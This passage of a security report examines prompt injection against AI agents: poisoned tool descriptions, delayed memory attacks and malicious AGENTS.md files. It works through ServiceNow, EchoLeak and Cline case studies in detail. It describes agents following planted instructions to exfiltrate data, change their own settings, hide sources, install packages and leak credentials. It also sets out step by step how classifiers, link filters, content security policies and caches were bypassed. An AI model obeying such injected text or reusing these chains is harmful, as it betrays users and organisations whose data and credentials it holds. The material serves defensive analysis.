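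A poisoned description can also make the model choose the attacker's tool over a legitimate one, or put private information into the tool call's arguments. Girrens and Wang note that this can happen before the model has seen any tool output. A system that treats only tool results as untrusted will miss it. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, for example, counts tool schemas as trusted, which is reasonable for a developer's own tools but not for those from a third-party server.

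Reading the description before installing the server helps, but the publisher can change it afterwards. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), which reports an analysis by the security company Noma, explains that an agent set to use a server's latest version fetches any new version each time it loads. A publisher could therefore carry out a "rug pull" by offering a harmless tool until enough people have installed it and then replacing its description with a malicious one.

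### Storing text for a later session

Agents increasingly keep information between sessions so users don't have to repeat themselves. Girrens and Wang continue the Acme example over two days. On Monday, the user asks the agent to find the invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains a fraudster's account number and a malicious instruction, but nothing happens because the user hasn't asked for a payment. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice they discussed the day before.

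If the harness shows the stored invoice to the model while it plans, the instruction in the invoice can change which tools the model uses. If the plan is sound but the agent takes the invoice's account number from storage, the payment goes to the fraudster. Girrens and Wang call the first a delayed planning attack and the second a delayed execution attack.

The delay makes the attack harder to notice. On Tuesday the agent may open no email or web page, so a check on incoming text has nothing to inspect. The stored information may also no longer show where it came from. If the agent saved a short note with "Acme's account number" and the fraudster's digits, the note looks like the agent's own work. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who wrote a passage largely by its style, so rewriting an outsider's claim in the agent's own words could make it more convincing. The attacker doesn't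 need to break into the memory, because the agent stores the false information itself as part of its normal work.

Much of the published evidence does not cover this route. AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so an attack during one task cannot affect later ones. Girrens and Wang had to build an extended version with linked requests to test their design.

Outside text can steer an agent more directly through files of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an AGENTS.md file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. The file was aimed at Codex and looked like a long, dull set of engineering guidelines. Nobody knew how it had got there, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval.

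When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it first changed its own settings and then installed the malicious package named in the file. They report that this happened in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the real package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project. The attack no longer depended on the model following the file's instructions, so deleting AGENTS.md would presumably not have undone it.

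Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads is trusted only if the user has worked there before. The 90% is the success rate when the folder is trusted, not the chance that visiting a malicious website leads to an infection. The figure comes from a company that sells protection against such attacks.

Claude Code was harder to fool. It uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md, and the researchers wrote one with instructions to save a settings change, presented as the address of a company's internal gateway. The change would send all of Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, to an attacker's server. Claude Code saved the change about half the time. With a captured token, the researchers could take over the user's account without running any code on the user's machine.

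Skills, another kind of stored text, are instructions, sometimes with code, that a user installs to teach an agent a particular job. Noma's analysts point out that a company can record every call to an MCP tool and every reply. It can also see when a skill loads, but if the agent later deletes a file, tracing the deletion to a particular line in the skill is largely guesswork. But a skill is usually a static file that the user updates by hand, so its author can't quietly replace it as easily as an MCP server's publisher can change the server.

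### How much of this text is in circulation

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a search for injections on the public web. Google first searched Common Crawl, an archive that copies 2 to 3 billion mostly static, English-language pages each month, for common phrases such as requests to ignore earlier instructions. It then used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each passage and assess whether the passage fit its surroundings, and people reviewed the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain examples of it.

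Many of the remaining injections were pranks, such as hidden text asking AI assistants to change their tone. Others tried to promote a business, add helpful context to summaries or keep AI agents away. One sent agents to a page that never finished loading. Google found a small number that tried to steal data and several that tried to delete the files on a user's machine. Most of these seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced techniques that researchers had published.

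The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute number, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. The archive excludes most social media and anything behind a login, and the search did not cover private email or company documents, where a targeted attacker would have more reason to plant text. The study does not show whether any agent obeyed the text it found. Because the search started from typical injection wording, it would miss unusual instructions and could not find an altered account number.

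Ox Security, which sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The components came from npm and PyPI, the main public libraries of JavaScript and Python packages, and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning and 16% ran code during installation or import. Among the flagged skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% ran code during installation or import, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

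These percentages cover only the components that Ox had already flagged, so they do not mean that a quarter of all skills contain an injection. Infosecurity Magazine does not report how many components Ox flagged, so readers cannot use its account to work out how common poisoned tools are. The total of 542,207 doesn't help, since it also includes ordinary software packages. An instruction to send data out is also not necessarily malicious, since a skill for posting weekly reports to a team's chat channel has to contain one. The survey does suggest that a scanner which looks only for malicious code would miss many suspicious skills.

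Data from ESET, another security company, give a better sense of scale. According to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026), ESET analysed nearly 900,000 skills and classified more than 3,000 as malicious and more than 25,000 as suspicious. Between March and May, the number of malicious skills rose from about 600 to over 3,000, but their share fell from about 1% to about 0.3% because the number of skills scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000. ESET's malicious category also includes skills that carry ordinary malware, and the count does not show how many people installed any of them.

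Automated scanners can miss malicious skills and flag harmless ones, so checking by hand is valuable. *Technical Report* (2026) automatically scanned an archive of the skills on the public site ClawHub, then examined the flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as highly malicious, including some that installed malware or stole data. The true number may be higher, because a skill that passed the scan would not have been checked by hand. A long file of plausible guidelines, like the one that fooled Codex, might well pass.

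## Why does one injected text put a whole workflow at risk?

A poisoned skill or a planted sentence does harm only through a program that has permissions the attacker lacks, such as permission to send email or move money. Ordinary software had this problem long before language models existed. It is called the confused deputy problem, after *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988).

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

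Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and choose a file for its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it let the compiler write files in the compiler's own directory, which also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and chose it for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

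The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did. The compiler had authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Hardy points out that the code for writing debugging output was correct when written, and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission.

Each part of the story has a counterpart in an agent that handles email:

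| At Tymshare | In an email agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| A customer who may not write to the billing file | An outsider who may not send mail as the user |
| The file name that the customer supplies | The text of an email or document |
| Permission to write in the compiler's directory | The user's credentials, which the harness holds |
| An operating system that checks the compiler's permission | A mail service that checks the credentials |
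| The overwritten bills | The report in the outsider's hands |

The mail service has no basis for rejecting an injected request, because the agent's credentials are real. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised.

The agent is harder to protect than the compiler. Tymshare's customer could use only one field, while an outsider can use any text the agent reads. Hardy could also fix the compiler by replacing file names with "capabilities", which identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it. A harness can limit an agent in a similar way, but an agent with several capabilities still has to choose among them, and injected text can influence that choice.

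### Tracing a path through a workflow

A developer can look for confused deputies by drawing the workflow as a graph. The nodes are untrusted sources, model calls, stored information and side effects, and an arrow runs from one node to another if text or values can pass that way. An attack is possible if a path leads from an untrusted source to a harmful side effect with no independent check on the way.

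A check is independent if the attacker cannot write what it relies on. A list of approved recipients that the finance team maintains would qualify. A second model that reads the same email is at best partly independent because the email may manipulate that model too, as *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* notes.

Suppose a company uses two agents to handle its supplier correspondence. Each morning, a summariser reads the new email and writes a note, which the harness saves in a shared notebook. The summariser can do nothing else. Each afternoon, an accounts assistant reads the notebook and deals with anything outstanding. It can open the company's contracts and send email, but the developers have blocked its access to the inbox to stop strangers from influencing it.

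```text
outsider's email --> summariser --> note --> accounts assistant --> email sent

^

|

company contracts
```

An outsider claiming to be Acme's auditor writes in and asks for a copy of the Acme contract. The summariser lists the request among the outstanding tasks, with the outsider's address. The accounts assistant later reads the summariser's note, opens the contract and sends it to that address.

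Neither agent exceeded its permissions. Writing those permissions as pairs of inputs and outputs shows what went wrong:

Summariser = {(inbox, note)}

Accounts assistant = {(note, outgoing email), (contracts, outgoing email)}

If the inbox can affect the note and the note can affect outgoing email, then the inbox can affect outgoing email. The developers had tried to rule this out, and the pair (inbox, outgoing email) appears in neither set. An auditor who reviewed the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong.

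A path makes an attack possible, but its chance of success depends on how each agent responds. Suppose the summariser passes on such a request 20% of the time and the accounts assistant acts on half of the resulting notes. One email then has a 10% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, an outsider who sends ten such emails has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting the contract at least once.

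### How the note loses its origin

The note no longer shows that an outsider supplied part of it, and the same was true of the account number that an agent stored on Monday and used on Tuesday. The harness can accurately label the note as the summariser's work, so the outsider's request reaches the accounts assistant as if it came from the summariser.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes that a record of where an action or value came from should survive later processing and the passage of time, and that repetition should not make a value more trustworthy. The false auditor's address might appear in the email, the note and the accounts assistant's draft, but all three copies come from one stranger. The paper's system keeps its records for only one task, so the afternoon run would start without the morning's records. It would still treat the note as untrusted, as it does every tool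 result, but would have no record that the address came from outside the company.

It is hard to keep track of where text came from when a model rewrites it. If the summariser condenses ten emails into five sentences, the harness cannot reliably match each sentence to a sender. *APEX* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions just before they take effect, warns that origin labels can disappear or weaken as a model transforms the values they describe.

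A cautious harness could mark the whole note as untrusted if any of the ten emails was. That is safe, but the accounts assistant would then need a person's approval to do anything important with any note, and the company built the workflow to avoid that work. Long sessions with a single agent have the same problem. According to a passage Willison quoted on his blog in October 2025, a summary of a contaminated conversation includes the injection, while clearing the conversation loses all the context.

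### The same email in four kinds of system

NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts AI systems into four levels by how much the model decides what happens next. In the examples below, the same model receives the same email, the false auditor's request, at each level.

| Level | Who chooses the next step | Example | What the email could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: one model call | There is no next step | A user pastes the email into a chatbot and asks for a summary | The summary |
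| 1: fixed chain | The developer, in advance | The system summarises the email, translates the summary and files it | The filed text |
| 2: branching workflow | The model, at points the developer has fixed | The model sorts emails into queries, complaints and document requests, and the last branch sends the document | Whether the contract goes out |
| 3: open loop | The model, throughout | An agent can use the inbox, contracts and outgoing mail as it sees fit | Any tool call, in any order |

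*From LLM to agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) describes injection in a simple chatbot as annoying and sometimes embarrassing, but often contained. But a chat window that automatically loads images from addresses in the reply can leak private data, and NVIDIA lists this kind of rendering among the routes for data theft.

A fixed chain can also be dangerous. If its last step runs code that the model wrote after reading the email, the outsider may be able to run code on the company's machine, even though every step runs in the planned order. NVIDIA recommends arranging such chains so that untrusted data never reaches a sensitive tool. Developers can do this because they know the whole route in advance.

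The levels mainly indicate how hard it is to find the dangerous paths. The branching workflow in the table has three paths, and a developer can inspect each one. An open loop with four tools and ten steps has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences of tools, before counting different arguments. NVIDIA concludes that developers generally can't list all the paths through such a loop, and that tracing the influence of untrusted data through it becomes almost intractable.

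Once the outsider's email enters an open loop, the developer can still assume the worst, that it may influence every later call, but can no longer show that a particular tool is out of the outsider's reach.

The serious risk comes from combining an open loop with sensitive tools. NVIDIA stresses that more autonomy does not by itself mean more risk. An open loop that can only search a public encyclopedia may give a misleading answer, but it cannot send anyone a contract. When an open loop does have sensitive tools, NVIDIA recommends cleaning untrusted data when it arrives and, if possible, tracing where its influence spreads. If neither is possible, a person should approve every sensitive action. Cleaning works only if the harmful part can be recognised, which is hard when it looks like an ordinary business request, as the false auditor's email does.

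### Agents that recruit other agents

The developers in the invented company chose to connect their two agents, but some products connect agents automatically. The Hacker News (2025) reported in November on a case that Aaron Costello, then head of research on business software at the security company AppOmni, had found in ServiceNow. Companies use ServiceNow to manage support tickets and other internal records. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and divide up work.

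Costello's main demonstration had five steps:

1. A user with few rights opens a ticket. This user can create tickets but cannot read other people's.
2. The ticket's description asks any agent that reads it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for another agent if it can't do so itself.
3. An administrator has an agent categorise the new ticket. This agent is meant only to read and summarise tickets.
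4. ServiceNow's software passes the extra work to a record-management agent, which can read and change records.
5. The record-management agent copies the confidential text into the new ticket, where the user with few rights can read it.

Both agents came with the product, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to make a malicious user an administrator and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

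The demonstration closely resembles the Tymshare case because the attacker is a legitimate user with limited rights. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of whoever started the interaction. An administrator started this one, so the record-management agent had the administrator's access when it followed the instructions in the attacker's ticket. If it had used the attacker's rights to request the confidential ticket, the rules that kept the attacker out would have stopped the agent too.

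Customers could easily overlook the connection between the agents because Now Assist automatically put agents on the same channel into one team and made them available to one another. According to AppOmni, ServiceNow confirmed that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. Costello told customers to put agents with different duties in separate teams, which removes the connection between them, and to require a person's approval before any agent changes records or sends email.

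Costello was describing his own test, and AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this sort of attack. He gives no success rate, and the attack worked only if the tools could run without approval. Still, the test shows that an administrator can create a dangerous path just by installing two useful agents. Tickets are also an obvious place for outsiders to inject text. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack chain against the coding tool Cline that started with a ticket's title.

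### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Few companies will draw a graph every time they install a tool. In June 2025, Willison proposed a shorter test, which he called the "lethal trifecta". If an agent has all three of the trifecta's features, an attacker can easily trick it into handing over private data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, published that October, credits the trifecta and a similarly named rule for Google's Chromium browser project as inspirations.

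| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | "Exposure to untrusted content" | [A] The agent can "process untrustworthy inputs" |
| Something worth protecting | "Access to your private data" | [B] The agent can "have access to sensitive systems or private data" |
| A way to do harm | The power to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal your data" | [C] The agent can "change state or communicate externally" |

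Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, the Rule of Two allows an agent at most two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three without starting a new session with a fresh context, the agent must not work on its own. At a minimum, it needs supervision through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

Meta shows how to apply the rule to an assistant that reads and sends email. To remove untrusted input (A), the developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders. To remove access to sensitive data (B), the developer could run it in a test environment that contains none. To control outgoing messages (C), the developer could limit them to trusted recipients or have a person approve each draft. An agent may also change which of these properties it has during a session. For example, it could research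 something on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

Both tests flag the supplier workflow as a whole, since outside email comes in, an agent reads contracts and email goes out. Applying them to one agent at a time is less reliable:

| | A: untrustworthy input | B: sensitive access | C: change or communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summariser | Yes | Yes, the inbox | Only by writing a note |
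| Accounts assistant | Only through the note | Yes, the contracts | Yes |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A developer who treats the notebook as internal will conclude that each agent has only two of the properties and so satisfies the Rule of Two. The accounts assistant starts each afternoon with a fresh context, as the rule suggests, but then loads the note into it.

On a stricter reading, saving a note changes stored information, so the summariser arguably has C as well and needs supervision. The note also counts as untrustworthy input if the developer considers who wrote the emails behind it. Meta recommends filtering a coding agent's data by "author-lineage", which would help if the lineage went back beyond the summariser. Willison's definition of the trifecta also covers the note, since it includes "any mechanism" that could put an attacker's text in front of the model. Both tests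 catch the problem only if someone traces the text back through the notebook.

### Harms that the simple tests miss

The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes a folder or pays a fraudster may never reveal anything private. Willison (2025) acknowledged this gap in *New prompt injection papers* and praised the Rule of Two for also covering changes of state.

Meta's original diagram of the new rule marked every pair of properties as "safe", including untrustworthy input together with the power to change things. Willison objected that this pair could cause harm even without the third property, access to private data or systems. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the third property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta relabelled the pairs "lower risk".

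The reply preserves the rule but makes it less simple to apply, because a developer has to work out what harm an agent could do before deciding which properties it has. For example, an agent might read public comments and post responses from a company's social media account. On Ayzenberg's reading, this agent has property B even though it sees no private data, because the account is itself a sensitive system. An outsider who controls what the agent posts can embarrass the company or mislead its customers.

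An agent with only A and B can still mislead its user, for example by reporting that Acme has changed its bank account. Meta considers misinformation a less serious outcome and leaves it outside the rule.

An injection can also cause harm through actions the user has authorised. *APEX* describes a user who asks an agent to answer an email using earlier messages in the thread. The recipient is correct and the agent is allowed to use the thread, but an attacker who wrote part of it may control what the reply contains. The paper treats this as a gap in the user's permission that only a task-specific rule can close.

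For many products, the larger objection to the rule is that following it would make them less useful. An email assistant is useful because it can read strangers' messages, access the user's private information and send replies. Meta accepts that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background work in which a person cannot approve each step, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Willison criticises the rule but considers it the best practical advice available while there is no reliable defence against prompt injection.

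### Is the flaw in the model or in the design?

If the summariser had not passed on the stranger's request, or the accounts assistant had ignored it, nobody would have sent the contract. Costello's ticket would have been harmless too. On this view the flaw is in the model, and the rest of the workflow only affects how much damage the flaw does.

The harm requires both a model that follows the outsider's instructions and a workflow that lets the result reach that person, so removing either one prevents it. If the accounts assistant could email only registered suppliers, the contract would have been safe from this outsider even with the same models. Tymshare's compiler likewise became unsafe through a change in its permissions.

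It is practical for developers to start with the workflow because they can confirm that a tool has been removed, while nobody can yet confirm that a model will never follow a planted request. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. He also lists more than a dozen AI products in which researchers had found ways to steal data through injection, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. By his account, the companies fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, which is a change to the workflow and doesn't require a better model.

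Even a model that never obeyed outsiders could still pay an altered invoice, so it would not make every workflow safe. The accounts assistant has a more basic problem, because its job is to act on the notes, and the notebook does not record where each task came from. "Send the Acme contract to the auditor" looks the same whether the task came from the finance director or a stranger, and no model, however good, could tell which from the notebook.

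A defender of the model-flaw view could argue that the summariser should have written "an unknown sender is asking for the Acme contract". That would help, but the company would then be relying on a model to preserve in prose a fact that the harness could have stored in a separate field.

A more resistant model matters most where developers can't restrict the workflow much, as in an open loop that needs powerful tools. It makes an attack less likely to succeed on every path, including paths nobody has noticed. If the summariser passed on 2% of planted requests instead of 20%, the outsider's chance of success over ten emails would fall from 65% to about 10%. Over a hundred emails, it would be back up to 63%.

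ServiceNow's settings let a request that a stranger had put in a ticket reach an agent with the power to carry it out. Costello told The Hacker News that his finding "isn't a bug in the AI", but the model was also partly at fault, since the categorising agent followed the request.

### How OWASP divides the problem

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes widely used lists of security risks. Two of them apply here, one for applications built on language models and one for agents.

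The OWASP GenAI Security Project's (2026) list for language models, released in August, separates how an attacker gets in from the damage they can do. Prompt injection is first, and "excessive agency", which concerns systems that can do more than they should, is third. According to Invicti, a security company, excessive agency rose from sixth place, the largest climb on the list. The prompt injection entry now also covers stored memory and how far an attack on an agent can reach, so the two entries overlap. "Improper output handling", which concerns software that passes on a model's output without proper checks, comes last, according to SC Media. Schneider argues that it matters even more for agents, and advises developers to treat all model output as untrusted, including messages between agents. That would include the summariser's note.

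The list for agents, which Giskard's *OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications 2026* (2025) sets out in full, divides an attack more finely. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* give short definitions of the main categories. The false auditor's single email would touch at least four of them:

| Category | What it covers | In the supplier workflow |
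|---|---|---|
| ASI01: Agent Goal Hijack | Malicious content changes what an agent is trying to do | The outsider's request becomes an outstanding task |
| ASI06: Memory and Context Poisoning | An attacker plants false information that affects later sessions or other agents | The task waits in the notebook |
| ASI02: Tool Misuse and Exploitation | An agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | The accounts assistant emails the contract |
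| ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent misuses access that it has inherited | It does so with the company's credentials |

Costello's case would add ASI07, "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". These categories help a company check that it has considered each kind of weakness. But if it assigns each category to a different team, every team may do its job while nobody traces the path from the inbox to the outgoing mail.

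The rankings are weak evidence of how often attacks happen because they rest mainly on a vote among practitioners. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* notes that prompt injection came first even though recorded cases are relatively few. The 2026 edition was the first to compare the vote with a collection of real incidents. In a statement published by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the vote and the incidents agreed most clearly on excessive agency, but Invicti reports that they fully agreed only on the disclosure of sensitive information.

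Bargury's advice is to "contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". The list for agents includes a similar principle, "least agency", which Aikido, another security company, explains as giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. That might mean letting the accounts assistant email only people already in the supplier register and having a person approve any new address.

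## What have real incidents shown?

In 2025, security researchers found that an outsider could send a company one email and make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions about the company's mail and files, disclose internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published it, and nobody has reported an actual theft. In February 2026, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of the coding tool Cline, probably after planting instructions for an agent that read public bug reports.

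### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, then Aim Security's research team, discovered the Copilot flaw and named it EchoLeak. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to click on anything. But the victim must still ask Copilot a question, because Copilot reads the attacker's email only when it looks for material to answer one.

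An outsider cannot use a company's Copilot but can email an employee, so the researchers put their instructions in an email. The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had trained to catch injected instructions. The researchers worded the instructions as if they were for the employee and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Microsoft had chosen to rely on recognising malicious text, but according to Ravia, good training examples of real injections are scarce.

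Copilot then had to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email would match only a few questions, so the researchers wrote a long one with sections on many everyday staff matters and put the same instructions in each. The important design decision was to let email from any sender into the same context as confidential documents. As far as Ravia knows, no setting that a customer's administrators could change would have prevented the attack.

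The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a URL on the attacker's server. Nothing stopped the model from combining a stranger's request with the company's data. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and compares it to an unprivileged program getting a privileged one to fetch things for it, which is the same problem as Hardy's confused deputy.

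The attacker still needed a way to get the data out, because Copilot could not send email on its own. Copilot could put links in its answers, and Microsoft used a filter to remove links to outside sites. But the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the notation the model uses to format its answers. It missed links with the address on a separate line, which Markdown also allows. At this stage, the attack worked if the user clicked the link.

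The researchers then replaced the link with an image, which the chat window would try to load without a click. The browser blocked the attacker's address because Microsoft's page had a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images.

The list included whole Microsoft domains, and some services on those domains would fetch any address a visitor gave them. The researchers first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, that needed no invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server using an address that contained the stolen data.

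Finally, the email included a request not to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the sources for its answer. The software around the model had retrieved the email and could presumably have listed it anyway, but Microsoft had let the model influence which sources the user saw.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken image. The attack bypassed a classifier, a link filter and a list of permitted sites. Each safeguard checked the form of a text or an address, but none checked whether information from an internal file was being sent to an outsider.

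Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The public announcement followed on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Microsoft was well placed to check because its own service would have relayed the data. However, none of these accounts explains how it checked.

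The only people known to have extracted data with EchoLeak are the researchers who were testing it, but some later writers describe it as a real attack. *The Chronos Vulnerability* (2026) calls it an exploit "used for mass-scale data exfiltration", which conflicts with statements by Microsoft and the discoverers. Even Reddy and Gujral write in their introduction that EchoLeak was "weaponized", though they state clearly that nobody observed an attack.

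The discoverers' account is also limited as evidence, because Ravia gives no success rate and Aim sold protection against this kind of attack. The basic method was already familiar, and Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of earlier data thefts. EchoLeak matters because a large company had put many safeguards in place and an attacker could get past them one at a time.

### Cline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with its code on GitHub, where anyone can report a problem by opening an issue with a title and description. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read each new issue and write a first response. This agent ran in GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs called workflows.

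The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the agent within days. He worked out how a stranger could use an issue's title to reach the credentials with which Cline published its software. Each link in his chain depended on a choice that Cline or GitHub had made:

1. **Who could start the agent.** Cline's settings let any GitHub user trigger it by opening an issue.
2. **What the agent read.** The workflow pasted the issue's title straight into the model's prompt.
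3. **What the agent could do.** Cline had given it a tool that runs any command, although its job was to read issues and reply. A title could tell it to install a package first, supposedly to make its other tools work. Installing a package can run a script inside it, and the model would never see what that script did.
4. **What the agent shared with other jobs.** The workflow had read-only access to the code and no publishing credentials, so it looked well contained. But GitHub lets workflows on a project's main branch use the same cache, a store of files that saves jobs from downloading them each time.
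5. **What the release job trusted.** Every night another workflow built and published a test version of Cline. It took program files from the shared cache, and it held the publishing credentials.
6. **What the credentials allowed.** The credentials for the nightly test versions could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

The fourth link is possible even though nobody can overwrite a file that is already in the cache. Since November 2025, GitHub has deleted the least recently used files as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 GB, instead of once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait a few minutes for GitHub to delete the genuine files, and store altered ones under the same names. The nightly job would then run the attacker's code with access to the credentials.

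In terms of the earlier graph analysis, a path led from a public text box through a cache to the release credentials. Someone reviewing the agent's own permissions would probably have ignored the cache.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately, and gets no useful reply to this or three later attempts |
| 28 January | A different account opens an issue with an injected title on Cline's real project |
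| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes an unauthorised version, 2.3.0, which stays up for about eight hours |

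#### What Khan demonstrated

Khan tested only the first part of the chain. He copied Cline's project, opened issues in the copy and paid for the model himself. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted command in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He did not poison Cline's cache or take its credentials. His account of those later steps is based on Cline's public configuration and his earlier research into GitHub's cache. He had already released a tool that automates the poisoning.

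#### What Cline confirmed

In *Post-mortem*, the company's account, Rizwan (2026) confirms that any GitHub user could reach an agent that could run commands, that the agent's workflow shared a cache with the nightly release job, and that Cline left Khan's report unaddressed until he went public. He also explains that when the team replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong token for npm, where users get Cline's command-line program. npm's management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed it had finished. The exposed token still worked, and somebody used it on 17 February, eight days after Cline had removed the agent.

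Two other safeguards did not cover this route. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone with the token can publish without going through Cline's release process. Cline had also set up "trusted publishing", in which npm accepts a release because it comes from a known GitHub workflow. In *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, Plate (2026) infers from the package's records that Cline had never switched off the older token-based method, so npm still accepted the stolen token.

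#### How the token was stolen

Cline has confirmed that someone used an exposed token, but Rizwan says only that an attacker "could" have stolen it. The evidence that the theft happened through the agent is circumstantial but fairly strong.

Michael Bargury used an AI agent to search a public archive of GitHub activity. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports that on 28 January an account called glthub-actions opened an issue on Cline's real project with a title much like Khan's test titles. About five minutes later, the account's owner closed the issue and changed its title to "user error". Khan did not publish his post until twelve days later, but his test project had been public, and Bargury concludes that the account's owner copied the attack from there. In the days after the issue was opened, Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way that, according to Khan,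 matches the traces his own poisoning tool leaves.

None of this evidence records the token leaving Cline's systems. The archive preserves the issue's title but not what Claude did after reading it, and Bargury could not recover the script that the title pointed to. Khan wrote on 9 February that the agent was the most obvious way in, but that it was unclear whether the attack had come through it. He was later more definite, saying in a quote in Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* that a different actor found his test and used it to attack Cline and obtain the credentials.

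It is also uncertain whether the same person opened the issue and published the package three weeks later. Bargury's report attributes both to glthub-actions with high confidence, but the working notes in his *Claude Code transcript* (2026) list this as an open question, since a second person may have obtained the stolen tokens and published the package. The published evidence supports little more than the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1680* (2026), which records that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent.

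#### Were there 4,000 installations?

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added line that installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. Many accounts claim this happened on 4,000 machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) takes its headline from another blog and refers to "4,000 installations".

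The figure comes from the security company StepSecurity, whose *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reported that the version "was downloaded approximately 4,000 times". Not every download is an installation. npm's *numeric precision matters* (2014) explained that npm's package library counts every time it successfully sends out a package file, including to build servers, mirrors that copy the whole library, and robots that download packages for analysis. Security companies examining the suspicious release probably made some of the 4,000 downloads.

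Cline's normal traffic points the same way. Plate gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to 17 February. If they were spread evenly, an eight-hour period would have

418,545 ÷ 30 × 8/24 ≈ 4,650 downloads

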